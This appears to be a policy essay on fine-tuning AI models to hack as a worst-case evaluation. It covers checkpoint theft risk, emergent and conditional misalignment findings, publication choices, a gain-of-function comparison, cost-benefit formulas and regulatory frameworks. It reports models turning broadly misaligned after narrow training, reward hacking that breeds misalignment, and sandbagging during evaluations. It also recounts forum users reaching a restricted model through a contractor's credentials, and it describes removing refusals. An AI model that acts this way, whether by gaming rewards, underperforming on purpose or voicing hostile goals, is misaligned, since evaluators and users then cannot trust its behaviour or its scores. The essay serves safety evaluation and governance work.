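In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies to let them improve their security before any wider release. Members of a private online forum began using it on the day of the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they got in using the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* that they guessed the model's location from what an earlier leak had revealed about Anthropic's habits.

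The group still had access when Bloomberg published the story later that month. According to The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*, the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and Bloomberg's source said they could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic said it had no sign that the access extended beyond the contractor's environment.

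The reports describe people using the model but do not suggest that they copied its weights. Anthropic could therefore end the access by closing an account, which would not have stopped someone who had the weights. But a developer might well ask a contractor who evaluates models to work on an upper-bound test, and the group apparently kept its access until a journalist asked about it.

Outside testers need to try training the model themselves to show that the developer's score is hard to beat, but every extra person with the weights is another possible leak. The developer can avoid handing over the weights by letting testers submit training jobs and test runs through a restricted interface on its own servers. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require someone to read all its weights freely, and SL3 calls for interfaces that make copying difficult. With this setup, testers can't use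 their own software or hide their methods from the developer, but the developer can see each job and cut off access.

### Deleting the checkpoint or keeping it

The longer a developer keeps the checkpoint, the more chances thieves have. If the chance of theft is q per year for each copy, and the developer keeps c separately stored copies for t years, the chance of losing at least one is:

1 − (1 − q)^(c × t)

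If each copy of the model had a 2% chance of being stolen each year (an invented rate), a single copy kept for five years would have a 9.6% chance of being stolen. With three copies, the chance of at least one being stolen over the same period would be 26%. These figures are correct only if thefts are independent, which they may not be, but they show why developers should delete spare checkpoints even if they keep the best one.

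Evaluators have legitimate reasons to keep the fine-tuned model. When a harder test appears, they can run the old checkpoint on it and compare it with newer models. An outside reviewer may also want to repeat a disputed run. Retraining from the original model costs money and won't produce an exact copy.

These benefits shrink quickly, though. Evaluators need to apply newer training methods to the original weights to update their estimate of what attackers can do, and the old checkpoint is of little use for that. In most cases the developer should probably decide before training begins when the checkpoint will be deleted, perhaps a few months after the release decision, and require somebody senior to justify any extension. Backups and testers' copies have to be deleted too. If every copy is encrypted, destroying the keys is a practical way to do this.

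The developer also needs a policy for the records of successful attacks, which may contain working exploits and can serve as training data. A few hundred examples sufficed in *CTF-Dojo*, which suggests that even a small leak could save an attacker a lot of work. If an attack relies on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, the developer should report the flaw promptly. OpenAI did this after GPT-5.6-Cyber found two flaws in Chrome's V8 software, and Google has issued a fix.

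### Whether hacking training changes other behaviour

A developer that keeps the checkpoint may want to use it again, for example to look for weaknesses in its own network. Before doing so, the developer needs to know whether the training changed anything besides hacking skill. Researchers have found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect they call emergent misalignment.

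In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which users asked for ordinary help and the answers contained undisclosed security flaws. As expected, the trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. After the same training, the later GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time.

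The controls are more relevant to hacking tests. Betley and colleagues trained some models on the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for example to teach a class. They trained others to stop refusing harmful requests, and neither kind became broadly misaligned in the same way. The researchers' explanation is that models learn the intent the examples imply, and secretly giving a user flawed code implies a worse intent than supplying it on request.

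If that is right, ordinary hacking training may be fairly safe in this respect, because a CTF challenge openly asks for an attack on a target built for the purpose, and nobody is deceived. Creating a helpful-only version resembles the other control.

But the controls may have missed misalignment that appears only with certain prompts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can leave a model that behaves well on ordinary questions but badly when a prompt contains cues from its training. GPT-4.1 had this problem after training on bad security advice that the user had requested for a class, but not when the examples were the model's own outputs. This tentatively suggests that imitating another model's attacks is riskier than reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts. Training on a model's own outputs doesn't always help, though. When users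 hadn't asked for bad advice, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 76.8% of the time after training on its own outputs and 56.3% after training on other examples.

Cheating during training is more likely to cause misalignment than the attacks themselves. Betley and colleagues cite research in which reward hacking led to emergent misalignment, and hacking tasks give a model many chances to cheat. According to Sabin, OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded cheating. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning with a grader that favoured bad advice. Helpful-only models also became misaligned when researchers trained them on such advice, so a developer can't assume that further training won't make a model without refusals worse.

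Nobody appears to have published a test of emergent misalignment in a model trained for hacking. The nearest study, *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* (David, 2026), gave security tasks to ordinary open-weight models and to versions with weaker refusals. The less restricted version of Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma succeeded on 14.0% of tasks, compared with 0.7% for the ordinary one, and neither took any unsafe actions. That is encouraging, but nobody had trained the less restricted version to hack. The gap in success rates also appeared on ordinary coding tasks, and the less restricted version of one Qwen model did worse than the ordinary one. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Cyber nearly always stays within a customer's limits, but this covers only one behaviour, in a product that the company wanted to be well behaved.

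While the checkpoint exists, a developer could fill this gap with little extra work by asking the model the same questions, unrelated to hacking, before and after the hacking training. It could ask them both in plain language and in the format of the training tasks, because Betley and colleagues saw more misaligned answers when the format was closer to the training material. Testing a copy trained for just as long on harmless programming tasks would show how much of any change came from the hacking tasks.

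Researchers disagree about how easy this misalignment is to prevent. When Betley and colleagues followed a Qwen model through training, they concluded that stopping early was unlikely to be a simple solution. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), which analysed more than a million answers, found that models learned the insecure-code task before they became misaligned, so stopping early avoided much of the harm. Only 2 of its 12 open-source models became misaligned consistently, and they were among the largest. Evaluators measuring worst-case capability often can't stop early, because they need to see whether more training would raise the hacking score.

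A developer can also try to repair the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But *Conditional misalignment* suggests that a developer should test the repaired model with prompts that resemble the original training before trusting it with anything.

### What to publish

Wallace and colleagues recognised that their paper might teach attackers how to do malicious fine-tuning. They published it because it gave only high-level details, such as the use of reinforcement learning to remove refusals, and they thought openness was worth the remaining risk. They did not release the trained weights.

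Withholding the weights is easy to defend because an attacker could use them immediately. It is less clear how much of the method to withhold. Without knowing how much computing power OpenAI used or seeing its full training set, another team can't easily tell whether gpt-oss had little left to gain from hacking training or the training was poor.

Publishing details also helps readers find mistakes. Readers can tell that the error bars in the gpt-oss study are mislabelled only because a footnote, which is of no use to attackers, explains how they were calculated.

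However, publishing even a list of failed methods helps attackers, who can avoid paying to repeat them. Well-funded states probably know most of what such a paper would contain, and novices couldn't use it. Groups with some money and training skill who don't yet know which approach works would gain the most. A developer also can't withdraw a method once other people have read it.

Methods are hard to keep secret. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that people can pass on a valuable technique in a few lines of code or a short conversation, whereas a company can lock away the file that holds a model's weights. It mainly recommends dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. In a hacking evaluation, the contractors who build practice targets don't need to know how the training works, and the analysts who calculate scores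 don't need to see the exploits. But strict separation makes it harder for colleagues to notice errors, so somebody trustworthy still has to see everything.

A developer doesn't have to treat all of its material in the same way. The following would be a reasonable starting point:

| Material | What outsiders could check | Help to attackers | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used, and scores throughout training | Whether the developer tried hard enough | Small | Publish |
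| Number of attempts, error calculations, causes of failure | Whether the scores support the conclusion | Small | Publish |
| Training tasks and reward rules | Whether another team gets the same result | Moderate | Show to reviewers |
| Records of successful attacks | Whether the successes were genuine | Large | Let reviewers inspect a sample |
| Trained weights | Whether someone else can get a higher score | Very large | Allow use only on the developer's servers |

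Confidential review can cover the last three rows, if the reviewer has enough access and can speak freely afterwards. METR had only some of that freedom when it reviewed the gpt-oss study, because OpenAI had to approve its account. For the study's biology work, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, partnered with OpenAI to run four more tests on the trained model. In a partnership like this, outsiders can bring tests that the developer hasn't seen, and they don't need their own copy of the weights. The paper describes no such outside tests for hacking.

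Readers still have to trust the reviewer, and few organisations have the necessary skills. A public statement would be easier to trust if it listed what the reviewer had asked to see and what the developer had refused to show. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the confidential documents, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. If it released the documents a year or two later, when the methods were no longer new, anyone could confirm they were the ones the reviewer had read.

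### How the material spreads

Hacking evaluations depend on material that other people can reuse. Competition organisers publish capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges for human players, and researchers turn them into tests and practice targets for models. Developers then train other models on the successful attempts, and some publish the resulting weights.

*Cyber-Zero* and *CTF-Dojo* made parts of this process much easier. Amazon's researchers explained how they produced their training examples and put code for both projects online. Universities, small security companies and criminals can all build on that work. Because the challenges and the original models were already public, the releases add risk mainly by saving people effort. *Cyber-Zero* may save the most, since it produced training examples without running any of the challenges.

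Most of the examples in *Cyber-Zero* came from an open-weight model, but closed models can also contribute to the spread of hacking ability. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that a safeguarded model's outputs can be used to increase an open model's hazardous abilities. Keeping a model's weights private therefore doesn't fully prevent its abilities from spreading to other models.

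Developers differ in how widely they release models they have trained for security work. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, while OpenAI keeps GPT-5.6-Cyber on its own servers and offers it only through Daybreak. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* states that customers need separate approval for the model. OpenAI verifies their identity, restricts what they may use it for, monitors them and has them sign legal statements. Since September, individual customers have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that prevents anyone from logging in with only a stolen password.

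Hacking-trained models can be very useful to defenders. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber found more than 400 flaws in the core of a popular operating system that could give an attacker extra privileges, as well as three critical flaws in a popular database. A company that deleted every hacking-trained model would give up discoveries like these. OpenAI accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry added risks from misuse and misalignment. It launched GPT-5.6-Cyber before publishing a system card, which it promised for a later date, so outsiders had less information to judge whether the benefits justified the risks.

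Vetting also becomes less direct as the programme grows. Business Standard reports that approved partners, including IBM, Accenture and CrowdStrike, can build the models into services for their own customers. The customers don't receive the models, and partners can limit and log each test's actions, but OpenAI has to rely on its partners to vet people it never meets. The forum members who got access to Mythos show what can happen when one of those people shares theirs. OpenAI could at least suspend the account then, whereas Z.ai can't recall GLM-5.3.

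A checkpoint from an upper-bound evaluation shouldn't enter a programme like this just because it scores well. Its trainers wanted to imitate an attacker and had no reason to teach it to respect a customer's limits. Reusing the practice targets to train a separate product is safer, but the developer would then need new targets for its next evaluation.

### The comparison with gain-of-function research

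Biologists have argued about a similar problem for years. Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and the most controversial experiments make a virus more dangerous. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn whether the virus might naturally evolve to spread between people. An American advisory board first recommended that journals leave out key details, but in 2012 it supported publication of revised papers, and journals published both. The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function research from 2014 to 2017.

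This closely resembles malicious fine-tuning. In both cases, researchers create something more dangerous than what already exists to find out how dangerous it could become. The result may help defenders prepare, but the researchers have to contain what they made and decide how much to disclose. AI researchers could also borrow useful practices from biology. Laboratories match their precautions to the organism, much as RAND matches security levels to attackers, and some countries require people outside the research team to review the work before it starts.

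The two cases differ greatly, though, and some of the differences make the hacking test easier to justify. A modified virus could spread on its own from one infected laboratory worker, while a stolen checkpoint does nothing until somebody runs it on suitable hardware. Software makers can often fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute. The forecast is also more reliable in one respect, because somebody will almost certainly try to train a capable model for hacking if its developer publishes it, whereas virologists can't be sure that nature will ever produce the mutations they made.

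Other differences favour more caution. A thief can copy a checkpoint perfectly, send it around the world in hours, and store it without a specialised laboratory. An agent with hacking skills can also act while researchers are still studying it, as Hugging Face discovered.

The comparison with H5N1 research is weakest on where the danger comes from. H5N1 was already circulating in birds, so Fouchier and Kawaoka could argue that the threat would remain whether or not they studied it. An open-weight model becomes available to attackers only when its developer publishes it. Because the developer could avoid creating this threat, it can't use the threat to justify making a more dangerous copy unless it is seriously prepared to withhold the model if the test shows it is too dangerous.

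## Deciding whether to run the test and what its result justifies

A developer should decide what it will do with each possible result before it trains anything. If it would publish the weights whatever the score, the test can't prevent any harm and only produces a dangerous file. Training is also unnecessary if the model already exceeds the developer's limit once its refusals are removed, because an attacker's training could only make it more dangerous. The choice is hard when a bad result would change the developer's decision, because the developer then has to compare the harm the test might prevent with the harm it might cause.

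### A simple model of the choice

Three probabilities are enough for a first estimate:

- s is the chance that attackers obtain the original weights, by downloading or stealing them.
- d is the chance that, if the model is dangerous, the test reveals this and the developer prevents the harm.
- h is the chance that the trained checkpoint leaks.

If a leaked checkpoint would do as much harm as the original model in attackers' hands, the test is worth its leak risk when:

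s × d > h

The chance that the model is dangerous doesn't affect this comparison, because if the model is harmless even after training, the test prevents no harm and a leaked copy causes none.

Suppose the test has an 80% chance of revealing a danger and the developer then has a 75% chance of acting effectively, so d is 60%. Suppose also that h is 0.5%. These figures and the values of s in the table are illustrative, because nobody has measured any of them.

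| Situation | s | s × d | h | Worth the leak risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 100% | 60% | 0.5% | Yes, easily |
| Closed model, some risk of theft | 2% | 1.2% | 0.5% | Yes |
| Closed model, very well guarded | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.5% | No |

The break-even value of s is h ÷ d, or about 0.83%. The conclusion is hard to overturn for an open release, because a leak would have to be 120 times as likely, but modest changes to the assumptions can reverse it for a closed model.

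For example, someone who steals a closed model's original weights still has to fine-tune them for hacking. If only one thief in three could do that, a leaked fine-tuned checkpoint would do about three times as much harm on average as the stolen original weights. The developer would then be comparing 1.2% with 1.5%, and the test would no longer be worth running at s = 2%. The developer's response may also be less effective, because it is already withholding the weights and can do little more than improve its security. If that halves the chance of theft, d falls to 80% × 50%, or 40%.

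The chances of losing the two files are also related. If the developer guards both equally well, each chance is roughly proportional to how long the file exists. For a checkpoint kept for t months and an original kept for T months, h ÷ s is then about t ÷ T, and the test is worthwhile when:

d > t ÷ T

If the developer deletes the checkpoint after three months and keeps the original for two years, d only has to exceed 12.5%, whatever the level of security. But if researchers keep the checkpoint on less secure machines, h can exceed s, and then no test is worth its leak risk because d can't exceed 100%.

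### Adding accidents and cost

A test can cause an accident, and will certainly cost money, even if the model turns out to be harmless. The comparison therefore has to include r, the chance that the model is dangerous:

r × s × d × L > r × h × L + a × A + C

Here L is the harm a dangerous model would do in attackers' hands, a is the chance that the test causes an accident, A is the harm from that accident and C is the cost of the test. Suppose that r is 10%, L is $10 billion, a is 5%, A is $20 million and C is $5 million. These figures are also invented. With d and h as before, the results in millions of dollars are:

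| s | Harm prevented | Harm from leaks | Harm from accidents | Cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 | 5 | 1 | 5 | +589 |
| 2% | 12 | 5 | 1 | 5 | +1 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 | −8 |

At s = 2%, the test now barely breaks even. Developers of closed models therefore need to estimate these quantities fairly carefully, while a developer planning an open release can get most of them wrong and still decide correctly whether to run the test.

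The accident term should include only the accidents that fine-tuning for hacking adds, since the developer would run ordinary hacking tests anyway. No good estimate of this term exists, because the accidents reported so far involved models not known to have had such training.

OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by monitored runs, so a million-dollar set of runs would need about $200,000 more. Delays can cost much more. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, and many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August because they did not yet meet its new security rules.

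Some precautions also make the test less informative. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes that the company should train frontier models without live internet access. This makes accidents less likely, but an attacker would let the model browse, as OpenAI did with the copy of gpt-oss it fine-tuned for hacking. An evaluator could instead provide a stored collection of useful websites and accept a slightly less informative test.

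### Safer substitutes for full training

The simplest substitute for fine-tuning a model to hack is a helpful-only model with good tools. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only version of o3 to approximate what attackers could get from that closed model through trick prompts, which is sensible because those attackers can't train it. The substitute misses whatever training would add for an attacker who has the weights. Leaving out that training would hardly have mattered for gpt-oss, but in *CyberFactory*, training raised a Qwen model's score by 28.5 points with the same tools.

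An evaluator could instead train the model lightly and extrapolate. The checkpoint is then less useful to a thief, but the forecast can be very uncertain. Suppose a model scores 30%, 33% and 36% after three runs, each with twice as much training as the one before. A straight line through these scores predicts 51% after five more doublings, or 32 times the training of the last run. If each measured score has a standard error of two points, the 95% range for that prediction is about 34% to 68%. The evaluator learns almost nothing about whether an attacker could reach 50%, even if the trend really is a straight line.

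The trend may not be linear either, because performance can stay flat during reinforcement learning until the model starts solving some of the tasks. A limited attempt can also use the wrong method.

The evaluator can first train a weaker model to find broken tasks and test the isolation. If that model is an old open-weight one, a leaked copy of the trained version gives attackers a less capable hacker than the stronger model would, and the original is already public, so it can't leak. But the gain from training may not carry over to the stronger model, because it depends on how well a model already handles tools and long tasks. This trial run is therefore a poor way to predict the result of the full test.

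A developer can also skip the training and assume that the model is dangerous. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes treating models as having crossed a threshold when the company couldn't rule it out, even without direct evidence. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI did this in 2025 when its models began to show advanced biology skills. It did so again with Astra, 25 days before it confirmed the Critical rating, so the stricter security was already partly in place by then.

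Assuming danger works best for closed models, because the developer can add safeguards and carry on. The developer of an open-weight model would have to keep the weights private, so if it wants to publish them, it needs evidence that the assumption is wrong. A developer that keeps assuming its models have reached the next risk tier will also eventually run out of tiers. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, requires its signatories to define at least one risk tier that the model has not reached. A developer that assumes the top tier has to write a higher one and show that the model is below it.

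The cheaper tests can all show that a model is dangerous, but none can show that it is safe. It makes sense to run them first because if a helpful-only version crosses the limit, the evaluator can stop without making a more dangerous copy. Full training is worth considering only if the model stays below the limit in those tests, attackers are likely to get the weights, and the developer would act on a bad result.

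### Marginal and absolute risk

A model's absolute risk is the harm it could do, and its marginal risk is the harm it adds to what attackers could do without it. Suppose a new open-weight model can compromise 60% of a set of test networks, and a model that anyone can already download can compromise 57%. The new model's absolute risk may be high while its marginal risk is low, and its developer could truthfully say that keeping it private would prevent few attacks.

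Marginal risk is the better guide to what a single release changes, but it also depends on what would have happened later without that release. If a rival were certain to publish an equally capable model in five months, the release would give attackers five months of extra access. Because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, developers can argue that almost any release adds only a few months of access. However, if each developer is confident that a rival will publish anyway, one of them is more likely to do so.

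Small increases in capability also accumulate. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 30% on some test, a score of 50% would be dangerous, and every developer considers a three-point increase immaterial. If each developer compares its model only with the latest release, seven releases at two-month intervals would raise the score to 51% in 14 months without any developer breaking its own rule. If developers instead had to stay within five points of the original 30%, the second release, at 36%, would break the rule.

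A fixed baseline therefore prevents the drift. OpenAI uses one for biology, where its High level depends on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Its High level for hacking has no such date and refers to removing "existing bottlenecks", which another company's release could already have removed. Amazon's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum quotes it, concerns help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". Each time someone publishes a better hacking model, Amazon's models move further below that threshold without becoming less capable.

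The European code is more careful about small increases. A developer can do less testing if its model is similarly safe to a reference model, which requires that it score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that add no material risk. The reference model generally must have gone through the full risk assessment or been on the market before the code was published. A model that qualified for reduced testing apparently can't serve as the reference for the next one, which limits how much small increases can add up across successive models. But light benchmarks don't measure how much a model would gain from an attacker's training, which can differ greatly between two models that score the same as released.

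OpenAI also has a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. An open-weight release could hardly meet the last condition, since anyone who downloads the model can remove its refusals. Fortune (2025) described the clause more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a Critical model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

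Even a good comparison of two models can miss harm spread across many attackers. The Forum considers it an open question how to define cumulative help, such as when a model improves a whole population of novices enough to overwhelm defenders. A test of whether one attacker can do something spectacular wouldn't detect that kind of help.

### What a good or bad result justifies

A reassuring result lowers the estimated risk but doesn't remove it. In the example above, the model had a 10% chance of being dangerous and the test an 80% chance of revealing it. If the test never raises a false alarm, the chance that a model is dangerous after passing is:

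(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90) ≈ 2.2%

With $10 billion at stake, the expected harm of publishing the weights falls from $1 billion to about $217 million. The test has been very valuable, but publishing is still justified only if the benefits are worth more than $217 million, or if there is a good argument that the marginal harm is much smaller.

A pass also applies only to attackers within the budget the evaluator assumed, and only for a limited time. The European code requires developers to state the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. For a hacking test, these could include a new training method that raises a similar model's score by ten points, or a tenfold fall in the price of computing.

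If the trained copy crosses the limit, the result is strong evidence against publishing the weights. The developer could still sell access from its own servers, improve its safeguards and reconsider open release once defenders have had time to prepare. The code lists staged access as a possible safeguard, including vetting users and holding back the weights at first.

Some results are inconclusive because the evaluator suspects that the model held back. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework offers two responses to such sandbagging. The evaluator can find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored if it hadn't held back. That bound can be hard to calculate, and a developer that can't calculate it has to go back to assuming the worst.

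### What the rules require

The European code has the most explicit requirements on elicitation. It is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to comply with the binding rules of the EU's AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. From 2 August 2026, the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

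The code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises both underestimation of the model's capabilities and deception by the model. It lists fine-tuning as one example, alongside better tools and more computing power. Signatories must also match the elicitation abilities of the attackers relevant to each risk. These rules do not explicitly require malicious fine-tuning. But if a company plans to publish weights and its own list of attackers includes a group that can train models, the company would probably need to do some training itself to match that group.

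Companies can cite several less demanding measures. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with this requirement. The measures it records include flexible limits on how much text a model can process in hacking tests. Flexible limits address one cause of low scores but don't show what training would add.

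The code also says that evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and that the developer has to take account of the security risks this creates. The code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers have to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, and the duty to protect a model lasts until its weights are public or securely deleted. A trained copy of an open-weight model is never published, so the sensible reading is that the duty still applies to the copy after the original is released.

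A model is exempt from this duty if it is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. The exemption is awkward because an ordinary model might qualify when its hacking-trained copy wouldn't. A cautious developer would use the copy's own score to decide whether the copy is exempt.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, relies more on disclosure and largely lets developers choose their testing methods. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to meet both this law and the European code. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the severe harm in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. It includes harm from storing a model, which seems to cover a stolen checkpoint, but its assessment process applies mainly to models that OpenAI has deployed.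 The framework's section on accepting risk doesn't mention fine-tuning.

American federal arrangements in 2026 were voluntary and harder to examine. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for an administration that had favoured speed. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, developers may give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets the government test with less interference from refusals, but it doesn't commit anyone to training the models as an attacker would.

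Another voluntary framework followed a presidential order of 2 June. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government discussed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others at the White House in August but kept it private. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent on 9 September, urged the president to publish it. Without the text, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government was asking for fine-tuning, or what an open-weight developer would have to show.

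The companies' own frameworks came before most of these rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes them as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's framework is the most specific about training. It suggests fine-tuning before a release of weights, and it counts releasing an existing model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment. Under the framework, a model fine-tuned from one below High ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant increase in capability, as there obviously is for a copy trained to hack.

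Anthropic's policy has changed more. Its first version committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February, Anthropic (2026) presented a substantially revised version as a voluntary framework with more transparency and accountability. The edition in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on risk reports and their external review, and an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Under this edition, the effect of good or poor elicitation depends mostly on what the risk reports disclose and whether reviewers can challenge it.

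A model reaches Google DeepMind's first hacking threshold, as listed by the Forum in February 2026, if it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Because this standard concerns added harm, an evaluator applying it to an open-weight release would need to estimate both what attackers could do with the trained model and what they could do without it.

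### Whether to require the test before open release

Tse and colleagues want developers to do malicious fine-tuning before any open-weight release, and Wallace and colleagues hoped that their method would guide later releases. The simple model supports them because, when everyone is about to get the weights, a small risk of leaking the trained copy matters little compared with the chance of discovering a danger while the developer can still keep the model private.

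But requiring every developer to run the test would multiply the hazards. If 20 developers each made a trained copy with a 0.5% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. Some of those developers would have weaker security than OpenAI, which couldn't contain its own tests in July. A few well-guarded laboratories, perhaps run by governments, could do the training for everyone. This would concentrate the dangerous copies in places that would attract spies, but it is probably safer than asking every small developer to build its own.

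The more difficult objection is that a compulsory test might not be informative. A developer that wants to publish its model benefits from a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to do the fine-tuning badly. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether this had happened, as they do with the gpt-oss study. A regulator that only required malicious fine-tuning could therefore receive many low scores without knowing which to believe.

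A rule could partly address this by specifying the evidence a developer must provide instead of the procedure it must follow. The developer would have to state the attacker's budget, publish the computing power it used and show that its training works on a model with a known hidden ability. An outside team would then get a fixed period on the developer's servers to try to beat the score. The European code already includes some of these elements, such as independent external evaluations and a description in each model report of how the developer elicited the model's capabilities.

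The requirement could also depend on the results of the cheaper tests. There is little reason to make a more dangerous copy of a small model that fails basic hacking tasks even without refusals and is well behind other downloadable models of its kind. The reason is strong if the model is close to the best closed ones. The threshold is hard to set because the gains from training have ranged from almost nothing to nearly 30 points, so a cautious regulator would have to include many models that turn out to be harmless.
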